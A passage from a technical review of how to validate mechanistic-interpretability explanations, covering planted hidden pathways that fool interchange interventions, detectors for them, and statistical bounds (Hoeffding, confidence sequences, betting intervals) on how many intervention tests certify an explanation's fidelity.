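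Some of the pathways are new units, and others push existing neurons beyond their usual range. In the hardest version, the extra signal is spread over 128 neurons that each stay within their natural range, so only their combination is unusual.

Liu and Chen compared ways of detecting successes that relied on a planted pathway. One method measures how far the altered activation is from the nearest natural one. Their own method forces neurons later in the network back into the range seen in natural runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the preference for that answer disappears. A variant first moves each later layer towards similar natural activations. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC across models and tasks. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a wrong-mechanism success above a genuine one, so 0.5 is chance.

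| Detector | Neurons leave their natural range | Only the combination is unusual |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest natural activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Forcing later neurons into range | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Moving later layers towards natural activations, then forcing | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Distance from natural activations is therefore a poor safeguard. In the pronoun task, the wrong-mechanism successes were usually closer to natural activations than the genuine ones, perhaps because a small change was enough to activate a planted pathway. Forcing neurons into range does well in the first column partly by design, since those pathways produce the kind of activity it removes. The second column is the more informative test, and no detector was reliable there.

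Learning an alignment makes the problem worse. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on the pronoun task in models with the first kind of pathway, 81 to 100 per cent of its successful interventions got most of their effect from the pathways. A high IIA would not have shown how those models normally choose a pronoun. Liu and Chen tested a penalty for unnatural activity in later layers only on GPT-2, where it reduced that share from at least 98.5 per cent to under 5 per cent and the success rate from 94–98 per cent to 87–89 per cent. Grant and colleagues had earlier trained alignments to keep swapped states close to the average natural state with the same variable values. In the price experiment, this reduced the divergence without lowering IIA, but they warn that hidden pathways may remain.

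The results for unmodified models are more reassuring, with at most 0.8 per cent of successful standard interventions depending on later neurons leaving their natural range. The exception was a version of DAS that Liu and Chen barred from using the main direction it had already found. In Qwen2.5-7B, 49 of its 154 successes on "is" and "are" depended on neurons leaving their range. Without planted pathways, nobody can confirm that these successes used the wrong mechanism, and later layers may compensate for the forcing in ways that distort the measure. The check would also miss most cases in which only the combination of neuron values was unusual. On planted pathways, it found at most 2.6 per cent of these wrong-mechanism successes, compared with 80 to 94 per cent of those in which neurons left their range.

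### What would settle the matter

Data cannot resolve part of the dispute, because it depends on what the explanation is for. If the explanation is meant to describe how a network handles real inputs, a mistake at M = 1 does not count against it as long as no real input reaches that value, but the mistake matters if an engineer plans to set M by hand. Researchers should therefore state the intended use before choosing which states to test.

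Whether errors at unreachable states predict anything about ordinary use is an empirical question. An experiment could score several explanations of the same language model on single swaps, on swaps of several variables at once, and on values drawn from the full range the hypothesis allows, and then check how well each score predicts an explanation's failures on new kinds of prompt and after deliberate edits. If errors from the full range predicted failures on new prompts, the unreachable states would matter even to someone interested only in natural behaviour, perhaps because the new prompts reach some of them. If those errors predicted only failures after edits, swaps of real activations would be enough for describing natural behaviour.

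The experiment also needs a way to recognise hidden pathways, including the combinations that current detectors miss. Networks with planted pathways could provide the ground truth, and the compiled transformer in the CAE benchmark could provide a known algorithm if the experimenters allowed interventions on its hidden layers. In the meantime, researchers can report IIA twice, once for all swaps and once counting a swap as a success only if its effect persists when later neurons are forced into their natural range. A large gap between the scores would be a reason to distrust the alignment, but a small gap would not rule out a hidden pathway.

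## How much a finite sample of interventions can show

A large network allows far more swaps than anyone can run, whichever states an experimenter tests. A published score is therefore an estimate from a sample, often of a few hundred swaps. A sample of that size can estimate the mean error fairly precisely, but not the maximum.

### An interval for the mean

Certified Interventional Fidelity, the framework that Asiaee proposed in 2026, starts by requiring the researcher to declare two distributions. D is the distribution of the inputs, and Π is the distribution of the interventions, which for an interchange test covers both the units to swap and the source that supplies their values. Each test gives a result Y between 0 and 1, and the quantity to estimate is

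$$\theta=\mathbb E_{X\sim D,\ I\sim\Pi}\big[Y(X,I)\big]$$

If Y is 1 for a mismatch and 0 for a match, the IIA is 1 − θ.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound from 1963, then gives an interval around the sample mean without any assumption about how the results vary. With n independent tests, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

$$\big|\hat\theta_n-\theta\big|\le\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}\qquad\text{so a half-width of }\varepsilon\text{ needs}\qquad n\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

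For a half-width of 0.05 at 95 per cent confidence, n is 3.689/0.005, or 738 tests. Halving the width takes four times as many.

Interchange experiments can easily break the conditions of this guarantee, one of which is that the tests are independent. Suppose an explanation fails whenever the source is of a kind that makes up a tenth of all inputs, and a researcher draws 1,000 inputs and tests all million ordered pairs. The score then depends only on how many of the 1,000 inputs are of that kind. Its standard error is about 0.0095, compared with 0.0003 for a million independent pairs.

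The researcher must also choose the explanation before testing it. If they try 100 sites and report the best, an interval computed for one site is too narrow. Dividing δ by 100 corrects for this, but raises the number of tests needed per site from 738 to 1,659. No such interval is valid for a score computed on the same pairs used to train the alignment.

### Checking the results as they come in

The number of tests, 738 here, must also be chosen in advance. An experimenter may instead check the score after 100, 500 and 1,000 swaps and stop when it seems good enough. Each 95 per cent interval misses the true mean 5 per cent of the time, but the intervals don't all miss in the same experiments, so the chance of at least one miss grows with each check. For ordinary intervals based on the normal distribution, that chance is about 8 per cent with a second check after doubling the sample, and about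 19 per cent with ten equally spaced checks. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018) describe the same problem in online product experiments in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, and *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) raises it for benchmark tests.

The remedy is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals C₁, C₂, … that all contain the true value at once with high probability:

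$$P\big(\theta\in C_n\text{ for every }n\ge1\big)\ge1-\delta$$

Because all the intervals hold simultaneously, the interval at the sample size where the tester stops also holds, whatever the reason for stopping. Asiaee's simplest version divides the permitted error probability δ among the sample sizes, using Hoeffding's interval at size n with δ replaced by δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²). These shares add up to δ because the sum of 1/n² over all n is π²/6.

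This protection widens the intervals. After 738 tests the half-width is 0.109 instead of 0.05, and reaching 0.05 takes 4,172 tests. Howard and colleagues give methods that produce narrower intervals, one of which stays within twice the width of an ordinary fixed-sample interval over five orders of magnitude in sample size.

### Betting intervals and the cost of a certificate

The width of a Hoeffding interval depends only on the number of tests, so it is the same for an explanation that never fails as for one that fails half the time. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, build intervals that shrink faster when the results vary little. For each candidate value m of the mean, the tester plays a game with a starting capital of 1 and bets on each result before seeing it:

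$$K_n(m)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}\big(1+\lambda_t(Y_t-m)\big)$$

The bet λₜ may depend on earlier results. If m is the true mean, the game is fair, and the probability that the capital ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The tester therefore rules out every m whose capital has reached 1/δ, which is 20 at 95 per cent confidence. The sets of values remaining after each result form a confidence sequence.

Suppose an explanation never fails and the tester wants to rule out a mismatch rate of 0.10. Asiaee's betting rule caps the bet at one half, so after the first few tests each match multiplies the capital by 1 + ½ × 0.10 = 1.05. The capital passes 20 on the 64th test, and the tester can then certify agreement of at least 0.90. With the Hoeffding sequence, the tester would need 889 tests to certify the same level.

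Asiaee measured these costs on the compressed digit networks, with each retained unit swapped with probability 0.1.

| Network | Agreement | Tests to certify 0.90: Hoeffding | Betting | Tests to certify 0.95: Hoeffding | Betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 512 units kept | 1.000 | 889 | 64 | 4,172 | 125 |
| 384 units, dropping low-variance units | 0.997 | 933 | 64 | 4,973 | 125 |
| 256 units, dropping low-variance units | 0.990 | 1,141 | 64 | 6,888 | 252 |
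| 256 units, merging | 0.984 | 1,219 | 93 | 9,849 | 342 |

The number of tests needed rises steeply as the true score approaches the threshold. Merging down to 64 units gave an agreement of 0.929, and certifying 0.90 took 1,813 tests with betting and more than the budget of 10,000 with Hoeffding. The number also depends on chance. The third network needed the same number of tests as a perfect copy, so it can't have had a mismatch in its first 64 tests, which happens only about half the time for a network with 0.990 agreement. For a network with an agreement of about 0.92, certifying 0.90 took 4,725 tests in one experiment, while the median over five runs in another was 1,217.

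Savings of this size matter more when each test needs a full run of a language model. Asiaee also tested GPT-2 circuits for the sentences about Mary and John. Each circuit was scored by how much of the model's preference for the right name returned when its normal activations were restored in a corrupted run. The 13-head circuit recovered 0.972 of the preference on average. Certifying an average of at least 0.90 took 102 tests with betting and 1,875 with Hoeffding.

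Narrower intervals can also settle comparisons between explanations. Asiaee ran two of the 256-unit networks on the same images with the same swaps, so the difference between them came only from tests where one matched and the other did not. Merging beat dropping random units by 0.033. The Hoeffding interval, with a half-width of 0.067, was too wide to show which was better, but the betting interval, with a half-width of 0.016, was narrow enough to exclude a tie.

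A certificate of this kind is a claim about mean agreement under D and Π. When o₁ ∧ o₂ is true on 5 per cent of inputs in the three-bit example, the false claim that the site carries o₅ has a mean agreement of 0.9525. Asiaee certified 0.90 for a network with an agreement of 0.954 in 249 tests, so a tester could probably certify the false claim at 0.90 with a few hundred tests. The certificate would be correct, because the mean is above 0.90. Similarly, a certificate obtained at a swap probability of 0.1 does not apply at 0.5, where scores are much lower.

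### Hunting for failures while estimating the same mean

A tester who has seen a few failures will want to try more swaps like them, but a plain average over those swaps would overstate the failure rate. Asiaee's solution is to mix the declared distribution with one aimed at failures, and then weight each result:

$$q_t=(1-\alpha)\,\Pi+\alpha\,\tilde q_t\qquad\qquad w_t=\frac{\Pi(I_t)}{q_t(I_t)}\le\frac{1}{1-\alpha}$$

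Here q̃ₜ is the failure-directed distribution, which the tester may revise after every result, and α is the share of tests drawn from it. The estimate is the average of wₜYₜ. An intervention that the tester draws ten times too often counts for a tenth as much, so the expected value is still θ. The mixing keeps the weights bounded. Without it, an intervention that the tester almost never drew could have a very large weight, so a single result could swing the estimate.

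In the three-bit example with the skewed dataset, only 2.5 per cent of sources have o₁ and o₂ true and o₃ false, but these fail on 95 per cent of bases. If the tester sets α to 0.3, giving that share of the tests to these sources and drawing the rest from the dataset, they appear in 0.7 × 0.025 + 0.3, or 31.75 per cent, of tests. Each of them then has a weight of 0.025/0.3175, or 0.079, and every other source has a weight of 1/0.7, or 1.43. In 200 tests the tester would see about 64 failures instead of nine or ten. The unweighted agreement would be 0.68, but the weighted estimate would still average 0.9525.

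Hunting can make certification slower, however. With α at 0.3, the Hoeffding half-width grows by a factor of 1.43, which roughly doubles the number of tests. The betting intervals do not have this fixed penalty, but certifying 0.90 agreement for the 256-unit network, whose agreement was 0.990, still took 131 tests with hunting and 64 without, because there were few mismatches to find and the weighting made each match weaker evidence.

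Asiaee concludes that hunting is more useful for finding failures than for certifying high scores, but the evidence that it helps find failures is thin. One task was to show that a network's agreement, which was about 0.55, was below 0.70. Ordinary sampling needed the fewest tests, with a median of 88 over five runs, compared with 118 when the hunt learned from past failures and 201 when it followed a fixed rule based on the network's weights. Nearly half of all swaps failed in this task, so failures were easy to find without hunting. Asiaee did not test the more promising case, in which failures are rare and concentrated.

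The weighting builds on earlier work in statistics. Asiaee names *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (2021) as the closest predecessor. That paper uses data collected under one decision rule to estimate how another would perform. It reports intervals that are tight in experiments but gives no theory of how wide they should be.

To check the guarantees, Asiaee ran 500 simulated evaluations for each combination of sampling method and confidence level. In the harshest method, Asiaee checked the interval after every 10 tests and stopped as soon as it excluded a value fixed in advance. Under this method, betting intervals still contained the true mean in 99.2, 96.6 and 93.0 per cent of runs at nominal levels of 99, 95 and 90 per cent. With hunting, they did so in at least 99.6 per cent of runs at every level. The Hoeffding intervals always contained the true mean because they are so wide. All of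 these checks used one compressed network.

### Finding an error on a small share of inputs

Suppose an explanation is wrong on a share p of the tests that a researcher might draw. The probability that n independent tests include at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 95 per cent gives

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

where the approximation holds for small p. An error on one test in a hundred takes about 300 tests to find, and an error on one in ten thousand takes about 30,000.

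Méloux and colleagues tested this relationship on transformers that a program called Tracr compiled from code, so their algorithm is known. Each transformer reads a sequence of ℓ numbers and outputs, for every number, how many of the others are smaller. The false explanation is correct except when the first number is the smallest, which happens in 1/ℓ of random sequences. It then predicts the highest rank instead of the lowest. For lengths from 2 to 15, the number of tests needed for a 95 per cent chance of detecting the error was about 2.5ℓ.

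The exact formula gives 2.2ℓ at length 2 and 2.9ℓ at length 15, so 2.5 is a reasonable summary of the range Méloux and colleagues tried but slightly low for rarer errors. At 2.5/p tests, the chance of catching a rare error is about 92 per cent. They conclude that the number of tests needed depends on how rare the error is, not on the depth or width of the network. The experiment supports this for errors that are unmistakable when they occur. In their gas simulation, where the results are noisy, detection took more tests.

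They also report that 30 interventions were enough to detect most of the invalid explanations in their benchmark. By the same formula, an error must affect at least 9.5 per cent of draws for 30 tests to have a 95 per cent chance of catching it. Their result therefore applies to the faults they planted, many of which were as drastic as a reversed rule. Thirty tests would usually miss a fault that affects one prompt in a thousand.

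The failure rate p depends on the sampling distribution as well as on the explanation, so a good guess about where the failures are can reduce the number of tests needed. In the skewed three-bit dataset, ordinary sampling needs 62 tests for a 95 per cent chance of finding a failure, and assigning 30 per cent of the tests to the rare source reduces this to 8. If the guess is wrong and the reassigned tests never include the kind of swap that fails, p falls by 30 per cent and the search takes about 43 per cent longer.

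### When a thousand tests find nothing

A researcher who runs 1,000 swaps without a mismatch has an IIA of exactly 1 in the sample. The usual normal approximation gives an interval of zero width, as if the score were certain. Medical researchers face the same problem when no patient in a small trial has a side effect. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the exact upper limit on the side-effect rate. If the true rate is p, the chance that none of n patients has a side effect is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to α (here the permitted error, not the hunting share) gives a limit of 1 − α^(1/n).

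| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible at 95 per cent confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00030% |

Carter and Woolson warn against concluding that a treatment is harmless because a small trial found no harm. The same caution applies here, since a failure rate of 0.3 per cent would mean 3,000 failures in a million uses. The 0.3 per cent limit also assumes that the researcher fixed the number of tests in advance. A betting sequence lets the researcher check the results at any time, and its limit after 1,000 clean results is about 0.6 per cent. The fixed-sample Hoeffding interval gives a limit of 4.3 per cent because it uses little of the information in a perfect record.

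None of these limits bounds the worst-case error. If each test can only give a match or a mismatch, the worst-case error is 1 whenever any permitted swap fails, however rare that swap is. Many such swaps could exist even after 1,000 tests without a mismatch. The percentile bound of uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso can still be used, and for the 99th percentile it needs at least 299 independent tests.

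If errors have no upper limit, as with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, rare cases can also distort the estimate of the mean. Suppose the error is 500 on one swap in 10,000 and zero on the rest. The true mean is 0.05, but a sample of 1,000 swaps has a 90 per cent chance of containing only zeros. Asiaee therefore clips such measures to a fixed range before averaging, arguing that extreme values may come from unnatural internal states. The guarantee is then valid, but only for the mean of the clipped errors, in which large errors count for much less.

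A tester can establish the maximum error directly only when the set of swaps is small enough to run in full. The task with 81 inputs has 6,561 ordered pairs, fewer than the 9,849 tests that the Hoeffding sequence needed to certify 0.95 for one of the digit networks, so a researcher could run them all. If exactly one pair fails, a tester who samples pairs without repetition must run 6,233 of them to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it. For sets too large to run in full, a bound on the maximum has to come from a verifier, since neither sampling nor an adversarial search can supply one.
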